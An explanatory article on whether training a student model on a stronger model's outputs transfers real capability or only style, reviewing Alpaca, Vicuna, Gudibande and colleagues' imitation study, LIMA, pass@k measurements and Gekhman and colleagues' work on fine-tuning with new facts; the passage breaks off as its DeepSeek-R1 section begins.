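# Does training on an AI model's outputs copy its capability or only its style?

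## What imitation training is and how capability can be told from style

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, appends it and repeats the process. Developers build such a model in stages. In pretraining, they run it over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The resulting base model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because both patterns occur in its training text. Developers then fine-tune the model on far less data, typically prompts paired with good answers, to make it respond usefully.

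Imitation training is fine-tuning one model, the student, to reproduce outputs sampled from a stronger model, the teacher, without access to the teacher's weights or probabilities. It costs less than having people write good answers. Most people in the field call it "distillation". According to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, that term used to have a narrower technical meaning, knowledge distillation, in which the student learns to match the teacher's full probability distribution. The two procedures give the student different amounts of information, so success with one is weak evidence about the other.

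Researchers disagree about what the student model gains from imitation training. It may acquire some of the teacher's abilities, only the teacher's style, or more reliable use of abilities its base model already had.

### What an outside user of a hosted model receives

The strongest commercial models run on their developers' servers. Customers send prompts through an interface and receive text, but they don't get access to the weights. Some interfaces also return probabilities, usually for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each step, according to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), a study of what such interfaces leak. Reasoning models may not offer even these; Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini lists token probabilities as unsupported. Where a company does offer them, a student model could in principle match the 20 leading probabilities, so Interconnects slightly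 overstates the limit in calling strict distillation through an interface impossible. But text alone is the usual case, and *SODA* (2026), a paper on training methods for this setting, treats it as the practical reality for models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before the final answer. This reasoning trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and companies withhold it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide for its Claude models, states that users never see the raw chain of thought. They can get a summary written by a different model, though recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 provide it only on request. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* also describes hidden reasoning with an optional summary, and Google returns summaries of Gemini's raw thoughts. An outsider who trains on such a model's outputs therefore sees the final answers and perhaps a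 summary of the reasoning behind them.

### Two training objectives

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the strict method its name. They worked with classifiers, networks that sort images or sounds into categories. Such a network computes a raw score $v_i$ for each category $i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(v_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j/T)}$$

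The number $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher value flattens the distribution, so that differences among the unlikely categories become large enough to learn from. The student, with its own probabilities $q_i$, trains to match $p_i$ at the same raised temperature. Carried over to language, where the model makes one such choice at every position $t$, the loss to minimise is

$$L_{\text{match}} = -\sum_t \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t}) \, \log q(w \mid x_{<t})$$

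Here $w$ runs over the whole vocabulary and $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes the loss as a divergence between the two distributions. The most common version of this divergence differs from the formula above only by a term that does not depend on the student.

Matching probabilities helps because the probabilities of wrong answers also carry information. A classifier shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still many times the probability it gives "carrot", and the ratio reflects what the network has learned about which things resemble each other. Hinton and his co-authors tested this on handwritten digits. A small network made 146 errors on the test set when it was trained alone and 74 when it was also trained to match a large network that made 67. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training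 material. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, once the researchers had corrected a single number that made it answer "3" too rarely. It can only have learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to other digits.

In imitation training those probabilities are gone. The student has a prompt $x$ and the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ that the teacher happened to produce, and the loss becomes

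$$L_{\text{imitate}} = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Imitation training uses next-token cross-entropy, the same loss a developer would use on answers written by people. *SODA* credits Kim and Rush (2016) with using this loss on a teacher model's text and calls the method the standard baseline.

An example with a three-word vocabulary shows the difference. Suppose the text so far is "Tomorrow's forecast is", the teacher assigns the probabilities in the table, and the student starts with a probability of one third for each word. Training changes the student's raw score for each word in proportion to the target minus the student's current probability for that word.

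| | rain | snow | hail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Push when the student matches the distribution | +0.27 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| Push when the one sampled word is "snow" | −0.33 | +0.67 | −0.33 |

When the student trains on the teacher's full distribution, a single example moves the probabilities of all three words in the right direction. When it trains on the single sample "snow", it moves away from "rain", the word the teacher rates most likely, and treats it exactly like "hail". These errors cancel over many samples, and the average push equals the one in the middle row. In that sense the two objectives have the same target, but imitation reaches it with more noise.

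More samples restore the lost probabilities slowly. In ten draws, "hail" doesn't appear about 35% of the time. A hundred draws estimate its 10% probability to within 3 percentage points, and ten thousand to within 0.3, because ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many samples. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), on detecting whose model is behind an interface, uses this kind of counting with at most 16 draws per context, but its test needs only a roughly correct ranking. Real vocabularies have many thousands of tokens, and every new context needs its own count. Nobody recovers a teacher's distribution this way for all the contexts that matter, so the student has to pool what it learns from similar contexts.

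The formulas show that sampled text carries less information per token than the teacher's full distribution, but the total can still be substantial. Where the teacher is nearly certain of the next token, as in the middle of a sum, one sample gives almost as much information as the distribution. A long worked solution also supplies thousands of training targets. Whether this is enough to transfer an ability is an empirical question.

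### Style copying, elicitation and capability transfer

*Style copying* means that the student picks up the teacher's confident tone, tidy lists and closing summaries without getting more answers right. Readers in a hurry can miss the lack of improvement. Crowd workers missed it when they compared imitation models with ChatGPT in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023).

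*Elicitation* is training that brings out an ability the base model already had. Suppose a base model solves a certain kind of equation only once in twenty tries because it usually goes off topic halfway through. If fine-tuning on a teacher model's outputs raises that to nineteen in twenty, users get a real improvement, but the model could already do the algebra before the fine-tuning.

*Capability transfer* is the most demanding of the three results. It means the student can do held-out tasks (tasks absent from its training data) that it could not be brought to do without the teacher's outputs. This is hard to establish, because someone has to have tried other ways of getting the student to do those tasks. One student can show all three results at once, on different subjects.

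How much a hosted interface protects a model depends on which of these occurs. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that outsiders who train on such a model's outputs may reproduce its core capabilities without its safety measures. If they copy only its style, the ability stays on the server. In elicitation, their base model already had the ability, and the teacher's outputs made it easier to bring out. Control over the weights protects less than it appears to only when capability transfers, because the outputs then give outsiders an ability the interface was keeping from them. The same reasoning applies to proposals to offer some biological tools only through managed access.

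### Measuring the gain

A raw score says little unless one knows where the student began and how far ahead the teacher was. The share of the gap closed takes in both:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{student after} - \text{student before}}{\text{teacher} - \text{student before}}$$

Suppose a student scores 20% on a test before training and 50% after, and the teacher scores 60%. Training has closed 30 points of the 40-point gap, or 75%. A negative percentage means training made the student worse.

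Hinton and colleagues already reported results this way. In a speech recognition task, their student captured more than 80% of the improvement that a group of ten networks had over a single one. They also cited another team's earlier student, which closed 28% of its gap. Hinton and colleagues' gap was only 2.2 points of accuracy, from 58.9% to 61.1%, so a few tenths of a point would change the share considerably. A high share also doesn't show why the gap closed. The cause could be transfer, elicitation, or the student merely learning to put its answer where the marking program looks for it.

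### Held-out tasks and control students

Testing on held-out tasks helps avoid mistaking memorisation for capability. The weaker test keeps only the test questions out of the training data, while the stronger one keeps out every question of that kind, as with the missing 3s. A student that does well on new questions but badly on new kinds of question has learned something narrower than the teacher's skill.

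A control student starts from the same base model and goes through the same training process without the teacher's contribution, to show what training does on its own. If a control in the invented example reaches 38%, then 18 of the 30 points came without the teacher. The teacher's outputs account for the other 12 points, or 30% of the gap instead of 75%.

Two experiments from 2026 show how much the conclusion depends on this comparison. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on reasoning from three commercial models. The control was trained on question-and-answer pairs without reasoning.

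| Accuracy of the student | GSM8K (school word problems) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Control, questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| With the commercial models' reasoning | 51.75% to 54.78% | 12.09% to 16.33% |

Nearly all of the gain on the word problems depends on the reasoning, but on the competition problems the control achieves at least two thirds of the gain. Without the control, all of that gain would have appeared to come from the teachers. The untuned model's score of below 1% on school arithmetic may mean that it seldom gave answers in a form that could be scored as correct, in which case much of the improvement there could be elicitation of ability it already had.

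*Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a stricter control. The teacher was a copy of the student's base model with extra training in counting letters, and the student was trained on its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. A control student was trained on the original base model's answers to the same instructions, with the same settings and random seed. The first student's letter counting rose by 16.8 points, while the control stayed at the base model's level. The gain therefore came from something in the teacher's text rather than from practice at answering instructions.

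### Many attempts by the base model

A control cannot show whether the ability was dormant in the base model. For that, researchers let the base model try each problem many times. The measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

averaged over the problems in the test. A model that succeeds 2% of the time looks hopeless on one attempt and has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 256. In practice one draws $n$ attempts, counts the $c$ correct ones and computes $1 - \binom{n-c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$, where the fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no success. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces this estimator to Chen and colleagues' paper on Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model.

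Average accuracy and pass@k (the share of questions solved at least once in k attempts) can rank two models in opposite orders. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three questions. One model solves them with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.003, and another solves each with probability 0.5. The first model has the higher average accuracy, 60% to 50%, but the lower pass@256, 84.5% to practically 100%.

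Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied pass@k to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which uses no teacher and trains a model on its own attempts, rewarding those that an automatic check accepts. The trained models scored higher than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with enough attempts, in one case by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Elicitation produces this pattern on a pass@k curve. In contrast, a student that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored above its base model at every number of attempts tested.

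Kim and colleagues had a base model attempt 7,500 mathematics problems 256 times each, removed the problems it never solved, and trained it on a stronger model's correct solutions to the rest. Its accuracy on a standard test rose from 60% to 68%. As the number of attempts per problem grew, however, the original base model caught up and then solved more problems than the trained one. Another model, trained from the same base on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, solved 70.0% of a 2025 competition set within 256 attempts per problem. The base model solved 56.7%, and no more with 512 attempts. Kim and colleagues conclude that learning from a teacher model extends capability only when the teacher provides new knowledge. The contrast between the two trained models suggests this, but they also had different teachers and very different amounts of training data, and the DeepSeek-R1 student solved just four more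 of the 30 competition problems than the base model.

Pass@k gives better evidence that an ability is present than that it is absent. Kim and colleagues calculate that a model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem could still have a true success rate of up to about 1.2%, and it might have done better with a different prompt. A high pass@k score can also reflect luck rather than ability. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in an earlier paper also titled *Beyond Pass@k*, describe a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers between them, so blind guessing would almost certainly find the right one within 256 tries. They propose counting the problems a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. On one group of mathematics tasks, their base model solved 15% of the problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1% in at least four fifths.

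Yue and colleagues read the model's solutions to check whether its correct answers were guesses. Of 25 school problems that the base model solved only rarely, 24 had at least one correct solution with sound reasoning. Guessing is hardly a concern in programming, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance.

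## Alpaca, Vicuna and the 2023 test that found style without knowledge

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of four base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). Touvron, Lavril and colleagues reported in *LLaMA* (2023) that the 13-billion-parameter model, or 13B, outperformed GPT-3, an OpenAI model more than ten times its size, on most benchmarks. University researchers now had a strong base model, and within weeks several groups had fine-tuned it on text from OpenAI's models. They announced models that looked nearly as good as OpenAI's and had cost a few hundred dollars to make.

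### Alpaca and Vicuna

Stanford's Alpaca came first, on 13 March. Its teacher was text-davinci-003, a model OpenAI sold access to. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) describe prompting the teacher with examples from 175 human-written pairs of instructions and answers to generate 52,000 new pairs. OpenAI charged them less than $500 for the text. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on it took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100.

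Five student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003, without knowing which was which, on everyday instructions such as writing an email or a social media post. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. Given the sampling error in so few comparisons, this result is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from 43% to 58%. The authors were surprised at how close it was and cautioned that the test was limited in scale and diversity.

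Alpaca's announcement already contained hints of what later tests would find. Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, because its teacher, text-davinci-003, also wrote short answers. Alpaca also hallucinated (stated false things as fact) often, "even compared to text-davinci-003". Asked for the capital of Tanzania, it named Dar es Salaam, which stopped being the capital in 1974.

Vicuna followed on 30 March, from a team at several universities. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the team gathered about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a website called ShareGPT, instead of querying a teacher model itself. It fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on them in one day on eight processors, for about $300. Pretraining the same LLaMA model had taken 135,000 processor-hours, roughly 700 times as many.

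To evaluate Vicuna, the team had GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, generate 80 questions in eight categories. GPT-4 then read two chatbots' answers to each question together and scored each answer out of 10. Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's, and the announcement's title advertised "90%* ChatGPT Quality". The asterisk referred to a note describing the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific".

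| Chatbot compared with Vicuna | Its total score | Vicuna's total score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, not fine-tuned | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca 13B | 583 | 704 |
| Google's Bard | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

Vicuna's total ranged from 638 to 704 on the same 80 questions, depending on which model's answers GPT-4 compared with its own, so these totals don't measure quality on a fixed scale. GPT-4 also scored weak models generously. Plain LLaMA, which often doesn't follow instructions at all, still got 74% of Vicuna's total, which makes Vicuna's 92% of ChatGPT's total look less like parity. The Vicuna team warned that GPT-4 was poor at judging mathematics and code, and that Vicuna was poor at mathematics and reasoning.

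The headline numbers spread more widely than the warnings. Gudibande and colleagues wrote that by May, many people in the technology industry believed the leading AI companies would soon have no advantage over freely available models. They set out to test that belief.

### Crowd ratings and benchmark scores

Gudibande and colleagues distinguished broad imitation, which tries to match the teacher across everything it does, from task-specific imitation, which tries to match it on one kind of task. For broad imitation, they collected ChatGPT outputs already on the web: about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research collection that pairs ChatGPT's answers with people's, and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5B parameters) and LLaMA (7B and 13B) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens. They varied the amount of data and the size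 of the base model separately, so they could see which made more difference.

Next they recruited 71 crowd workers to compare the students with ChatGPT on 255 prompts absent from the training data. Three workers judged each pair of answers without knowing the source, and the majority decided. The workers rated about 70% of the student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. By this measure the student had caught up, though ties counted in the student's favour, so a perfect copy of ChatGPT would also have scored above 50%.

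The researchers tested the models on MMLU (a large set of multiple-choice exam questions), HumanEval (a set of short programming problems) and Natural Questions (which asks for facts found in Wikipedia). On all three, the students with broad training did no better than the base model they had started from, and some did worse. Adding more imitation data didn't help, but using a larger base model improved results on all three benchmarks.

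The crowd workers' ratings followed the same two trends. They levelled off quickly as the amount of imitation data grew but kept rising with the size of the base model. The workers therefore noticed some differences in quality, but they missed how far the best student model still was from ChatGPT.

One pair of answers in the study shows how they could miss this. The question was how "actor-critic" methods improve on REINFORCE, an older method of reinforcement learning. ChatGPT opened with an overview, listed several differences and finished with a summary, and most of what it wrote was correct. The student's answer had the same layout and the same confident tone. But the student wrote that standard REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when it has no critic at all, and the rest of the list was no more accurate. A reader who doesn't know the subject couldn't tell which answer was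 correct.

Gudibande and colleagues also measured stylistic resemblance directly. They compared each model's answers with one ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. They used a second ChatGPT answer as a rough upper limit, since ChatGPT's own answers to a prompt vary. The last column shows the share of the gap closed on these style measures, though that figure is usually calculated for test scores.

| Resemblance to ChatGPT's answer | LLaMA | Student, 20M tokens | Student, 150M tokens | ChatGPT's second answer | Share of the gap closed |
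|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Writes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
| Overlap in words used | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 94% |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

On most of these measures, the student closed nearly the whole gap with the teacher, but the same training closed none of the gap on the benchmarks. This is the clearest published case of style copying. The student matched the teacher's authoritative tone after 20 million tokens, the smallest amount in the table, while its use of lists was still catching up at 150 million.

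In copying ChatGPT's style, the students also learned to decline some requests, so the more imitation data they trained on, the less toxic text they produced in a standard test. A student trained on a cautious teacher's ordinary conversations copies some of its caution, so the Frontier Model Forum's worry that students lack the teacher's safety measures doesn't always hold. Still, Taori and colleagues considered Alpaca's safety measures inadequate for general use.

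### Why raters missed the difference

Gudibande and colleagues' explanation is that crowd workers who lack expertise or time judge an answer by how confident and well organised it is. The design of the comparison may have made this worse. The researchers had removed programming prompts because crowd workers can't judge them reliably, but this also removed a type of answer that can be checked by running it.

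Replacing the crowd workers with GPT-4 didn't solve the problem. GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT somewhat more often than they had, but its ratings followed the same trends. LMSYS had relied entirely on GPT-4's ratings to evaluate Vicuna.

Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, May 2023) measured how often judges of chatbot answers agreed, with half credit when only one of the two called a tie. Two crowd workers agreed 82% of the time, two of the paper's authors agreed 78% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with either group at about the same rate. If all the judges respond to the same lists and the same tone, they will agree even about wrong answers.

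The weakness persisted after 2023. Lambert says in *Lecture 9*, part of a course on training language models with human feedback, that average users still prefer longer answers, which seem more thorough and trustworthy to them. In April 2024 a 7B model supposedly beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a popular test judged by a language model. Gaming the test with longer answers became so common that its maintainers added a correction for length. A year later Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick had come second on Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on pairs of anonymous answers. The version on the site was experimental and tuned to write long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The model that Meta actually released ranked far down the list when the site later added it.

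### New knowledge or short answers

Gudibande and colleagues had more success with task-specific imitation. They took ten question-answer pairs from Natural Questions and had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar ones. The questions are short and factual, and the answers are a few words at most. For example, the answer to "name of the bird in the lion king" is "Zazu". They trained LLaMA on these 6,000 examples alone and compared it with the students trained on broad chat data.

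| Natural Questions, % correct | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, before training | 17 | 20 |
| Student, broad chat data | 10 | 15 |
| Student, 6,000 targeted examples | 22 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | 31 |
| Share of the gap closed, broad data | −50% | −45% |
| Share of the gap closed, targeted data | 36% | 64% |

ChatGPT led the 13B base model by 11 points. Broad training lowered the base model's score by 5 points, while targeted training raised it by 7, closing 64% of the gap, even though the broad dataset was many times larger. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying one specific behaviour from ChatGPT is far more feasible than matching its abilities in general.

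It is less clear that this training taught the model facts. The test counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly, so a model that writes "The bird in The Lion King is called Zazu, a hornbill who serves as the king's adviser" is marked wrong even though it names the right bird. Training on 6,000 questions with short answers teaches a model to answer in a few words, which could raise its score considerably without adding any facts.

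Touvron and colleagues' LLaMA results allow a check, because the team tested the base models on Natural Questions with different numbers of solved examples in the prompt. The examples show the model what an answer should look like without changing its weights.

| LLaMA on Natural Questions, % correct | No examples | 1 example | 5 examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 16.8 | 18.7 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
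| 13B | 20.1 | 23.4 | 28.1 | 31.9 |

With five examples in the prompt, the 7B base model scored the same as its targeted student, and the 13B base model scored one point higher than its own. With 64 examples, the 13B base model passed ChatGPT's 31%. ChatGPT would probably also have gained from examples, so this doesn't show that LLaMA equals it in factual knowledge. But the base model could already produce as many correct answers as the targeted student without a teacher, so the targeted gain looks like elicitation by the definitions used here.

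Gudibande and colleagues describe their Natural Questions test as having three examples in the prompt, but write in the note to their results table that it had none. If there had been three, the base models would already have seen the answer format and the comparison would be weaker. There were probably none, because the base models' scores of 17% and 20% match Touvron and colleagues' figures without examples and are clearly below their figures with even one.

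The task itself supports the same conclusion, because facts of this sort are mostly independent of each other. Learning the name of a bird in a film doesn't help someone know who won the World Series in 1988. Unless the 6,000 training questions happened to cover the facts in the test, the student must have answered from what LLaMA already knew. Gudibande and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a control student that could have settled the matter, such as one trained on 6,000 same-format questions that LLaMA could already answer.

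The same doubt applies to the fall from 20% to 15%. Broad chat data trains a model to reply in full sentences and paragraphs, which exact matching penalizes. Gudibande and colleagues suspected a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. So the student trained on broad data may have retained about as much knowledge as before but expressed it in a form that the scoring rejected. The table shows only that 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversation brought no visible gain in factual knowledge.

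Task-specific data also beat general chat data in a later experiment that didn't use ChatGPT as the teacher. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares models fine-tuned on the 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers from *LIMA* with models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of the task being tested. The models trained on task examples did far better on school mathematics and on questions that require combining several facts. The two datasets were the same size this time, so the advantage came from their content.

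### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Gudibande and colleagues argue that 150 million tokens from a stronger model taught the student so little because ChatGPT gained far more knowledge than LLaMA during pretraining, and fine-tuning data is too small to make up the difference. Meta had trained the 7B and 13B LLaMA models on a trillion tokens each, more than 6,000 times the largest imitation dataset in the study. On this view, fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has.

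John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had argued in a talk that spring that imitation could even do harm. If the base model already contains the correct answer to a training question, training on that answer teaches the model to retrieve and report it. If the model lacks that information, the same training teaches it to give a specific, confident answer anyway, and it learns to make things up on other questions too. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported Schulman's prediction that a smaller model trained in Alpaca's way would learn to follow instructions but would also hallucinate more often.

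The trouble is that people and teacher models write training answers without information about what the base model has learned. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a written version of Schulman's argument with additions, Goldberg (2023) points out that the mismatch also works in the other direction. When the teacher's answer is "I don't know", the student learns to decline, even if its own base model has the answer. Goldberg confines the argument to questions that a model must answer from memory. Imitation should work well for tasks such as summarising or translating a text in the prompt, because the prompt contains everything the student needs.

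Readers raised two objections in the comments under Goldberg's essay. Some said the argument assumes a model's knowledge is fixed during fine-tuning, whereas training that adjusts all the weights can also store new facts, as pretraining does. Another reader cited OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In those results, models fine-tuned on example answers hallucinated less than both the base models and models given further training with reinforcement learning. At the time, nobody in the discussion had an experiment that isolated the effect.

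In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues named the general idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. ("Alignment" here means making a base model behave as a helpful assistant.) If this is right, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on just 1,000. They took 750 from internet forums and how-to articles, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

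People then compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts. They found its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and better than Alpaca's more often than not. Zhou and colleagues had trained this version of Alpaca themselves, using the same 65B base model as LIMA and the original 52,000 examples from text-davinci-003. LIMA is therefore a rough control for Alpaca, with the same base model, a fiftieth as many examples and no teacher model. Since raters still preferred LIMA, Alpaca's developers could have made their model as pleasant to use without text-davinci-003.

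In a side experiment with a 7B model, Zhou and colleagues increased the number of forum examples up to sixteenfold, but the helpfulness scores ChatGPT gave its answers stayed level. By contrast, thirty sample dialogues raised the share of excellent replies in longer conversations from 45% to 76%. Zhou and colleagues took so large a gain from so few examples as a sign that the base model could already hold a conversation.

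Their hypothesis is about knowledge and ability, but they supported it mostly with preference ratings, which had misled people about Alpaca and Vicuna. A model can win such comparisons because of its style. To learn whether fine-tuning adds knowledge, researchers had to find out what a model already knew, fine-tune it on information it lacked, and then test it on facts.

### Teaching a model facts it does not know

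Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did this with PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and short questions generated from the fact database Wikidata. To test whether the model knew a fact, they asked for it with ten different prompts and drew 17 answers for each. If none of the 170 answers was correct, they labelled the fact unknown. This group included 36% of the questions, such as "Where is Benedict located?" (the expected answer is Hubbard County). They sorted the known facts into three grades by how reliably the model produced them.

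Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on training sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts. All the training answers were correct, which is the best case for a student model, since a real teacher model makes mistakes. The test questions were about other facts, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When its accuracy on separate check questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, it reproduced most of the known training examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown examples did no damage, and removing them made almost no difference. With 50 passes it had memorised everything, and by then its answers to other questions had deteriorated. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship in a formula fitted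 to all their training runs:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3 \, k - 8.3 \, u$$

Here $k$ is the fraction of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and $u$ is the same fraction for unknown facts. A model that has learned a training set of only known facts should therefore score about 44% on the test, and one that has learned only unknown facts about 29%. A model trained to the end on unknown facts actually scored slightly lower, at 25.8%. Even on facts that the base model had known firmly, its accuracy fell to 56%, from 96% at the earlier stopping point.

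The damage also spread to questions about seven types of relation that Gekhman and colleagues had kept out of training, where the effect was a little under half as large. For example, learning unfamiliar place names could make the model less reliable about who founded a company. Schulman's mechanism predicts this, since a habit of guessing isn't tied to a subject. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a more mechanical account from the same year, in which learning a new fact makes the words of the answer more probable even in unrelated contexts.

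Goldberg's readers were therefore partly right. Fine-tuning can store new facts, and with enough repetition the model memorised all of them. But it learns them one at a time, and learning them makes it less accurate on other facts. Copying ChatGPT's knowledge this way would mean collecting it fact by fact, which fits Gudibande and colleagues' estimate that closing the gap would take a dataset closer in size to pretraining data.

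This mechanism probably does not explain the drop on Natural Questions. Gudibande and colleagues trained on their data for only one pass, while in Gekhman and colleagues' runs the harm appeared after many passes. The models and data were different, so the comparison is rough, but it makes the mismatch in answer format the more likely cause.

Gekhman and colleagues' results support only half of the superficial alignment hypothesis. The model did get almost all its knowledge from pretraining, but fine-tuning did more than set the format, because the choice of examples changed how much of that knowledge the model could use. The model correctly answered 60% of the test questions about half-known facts after training on facts it knew firmly, and 70% after training on half-known facts, with practically no loss elsewhere. Both training sets had the same format, so the gain came from eliciting knowledge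 the model already had, not from style.

They also tried a remedy, replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". Before this change, the model answered every test question and got 43% right. With half the training set relabelled, it answered 59% of the questions and got 62% of those right, or 36% of all questions. It made far fewer errors, but it also withheld some answers it would have got right, a drawback Goldberg had foreseen for students whose teachers decline to answer.

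These results come from one model and one type of short question. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million answers just to sort the facts, which made the work hard to repeat on other models. They left open whether long answers behave the same way.

### The limits of the 2023 result

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation, which they called "a false promise", does little when the student's base model is much weaker than the teacher. But if two groups have equally good base models, one can easily copy the manner and behaviour of the other's product. They thought that in 2023 companies with better pretraining had little to fear from imitators, while companies that relied on a common base model and their own fine-tuning data had more to fear.

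They listed several reasons why the result might not last. ChatGPT's training data might have included some of the test questions, which would inflate its lead. They had collected their own data in simple ways and trained only on the teacher's answers, although an imitator could also have the teacher score the student's attempts and use those scores for reinforcement learning. The experiments also don't show how a much stronger base model would respond, because the largest one tested had 13B parameters.

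Later base models are far better, but that alone did not make imitation reliable, because training can weaken a student's existing abilities as well as bring them out. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports tests of recent students, which can often reason well before any further training. Most of them scored lower after training on a teacher's worked reasoning than before it. Earlier studies had compared students only with each other and had not reported their scores before training, so they would have missed such a drop.

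Work on other training methods has weakened the view that everything after pretraining is style. Lambert's example is Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024. Its developers first fine-tuned it on example answers and then trained it on pairs of answers, one marked as better. The second stage made it chattier and improved its scores in mathematics and programming. Lambert considers the "just style" criticism partly outgrown. The training may still have only elicited abilities the model already had, as reinforcement learning appeared to do in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

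The 2023 tests were limited most by the kinds of ability they could detect and the data the student models had to learn from. The best evidence for the pretraining view involves isolated facts, which are the least favourable case for learning from examples because one fact doesn't help with the next. Procedures do apply to new cases, so a model that learns how to carry a digit can add numbers that appear nowhere in its training data. One of Goldberg's readers mentioned a talk in which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described how Khan Academy had fine-tuned a model to do arithmetic correctly.

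Conversations with ChatGPT contain few examples of this sort. Gudibande and colleagues checked 50 ShareGPT queries by hand and found that roughly a sixth were about programming, yet the student models did not improve at programming. But the answers in such conversations mostly present finished results, whereas the student models that DeepSeek released in 2025 were trained on reasoning traces, which also contain the intermediate steps.

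## DeepSeek-R1's distilled models: reasoning learned from worked solutions

One reply to the sceptics of 2023 was that imitators had collected the wrong kind of text. That June, Microsoft researchers introduced Orca, the first prominent student model meant to address this problem. They trained it on a larger model's explanations as well as its answers. *TraceForge* (2026), a paper on reasoning traces, lists Orca among the forerunners of the student models that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released in January 2025.

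Explanations can help because they break a hard prediction into easier ones. Suppose a training example is the problem 47 × 36. A student model trained on only the answer, 1,692, has to predict it in one step, and that number is of little use in other problems. If the text first works out 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282 and then adds them, each step is fairly easy to predict from the ones before it, and the same procedure works for other products. The student can also write out such steps when it is tested, which lets it use more computation on harder problems.

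### How DeepSeek made the training data

DeepSeek's teacher was R1, a reasoning model whose weights the company published. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company describes the work in four steps:

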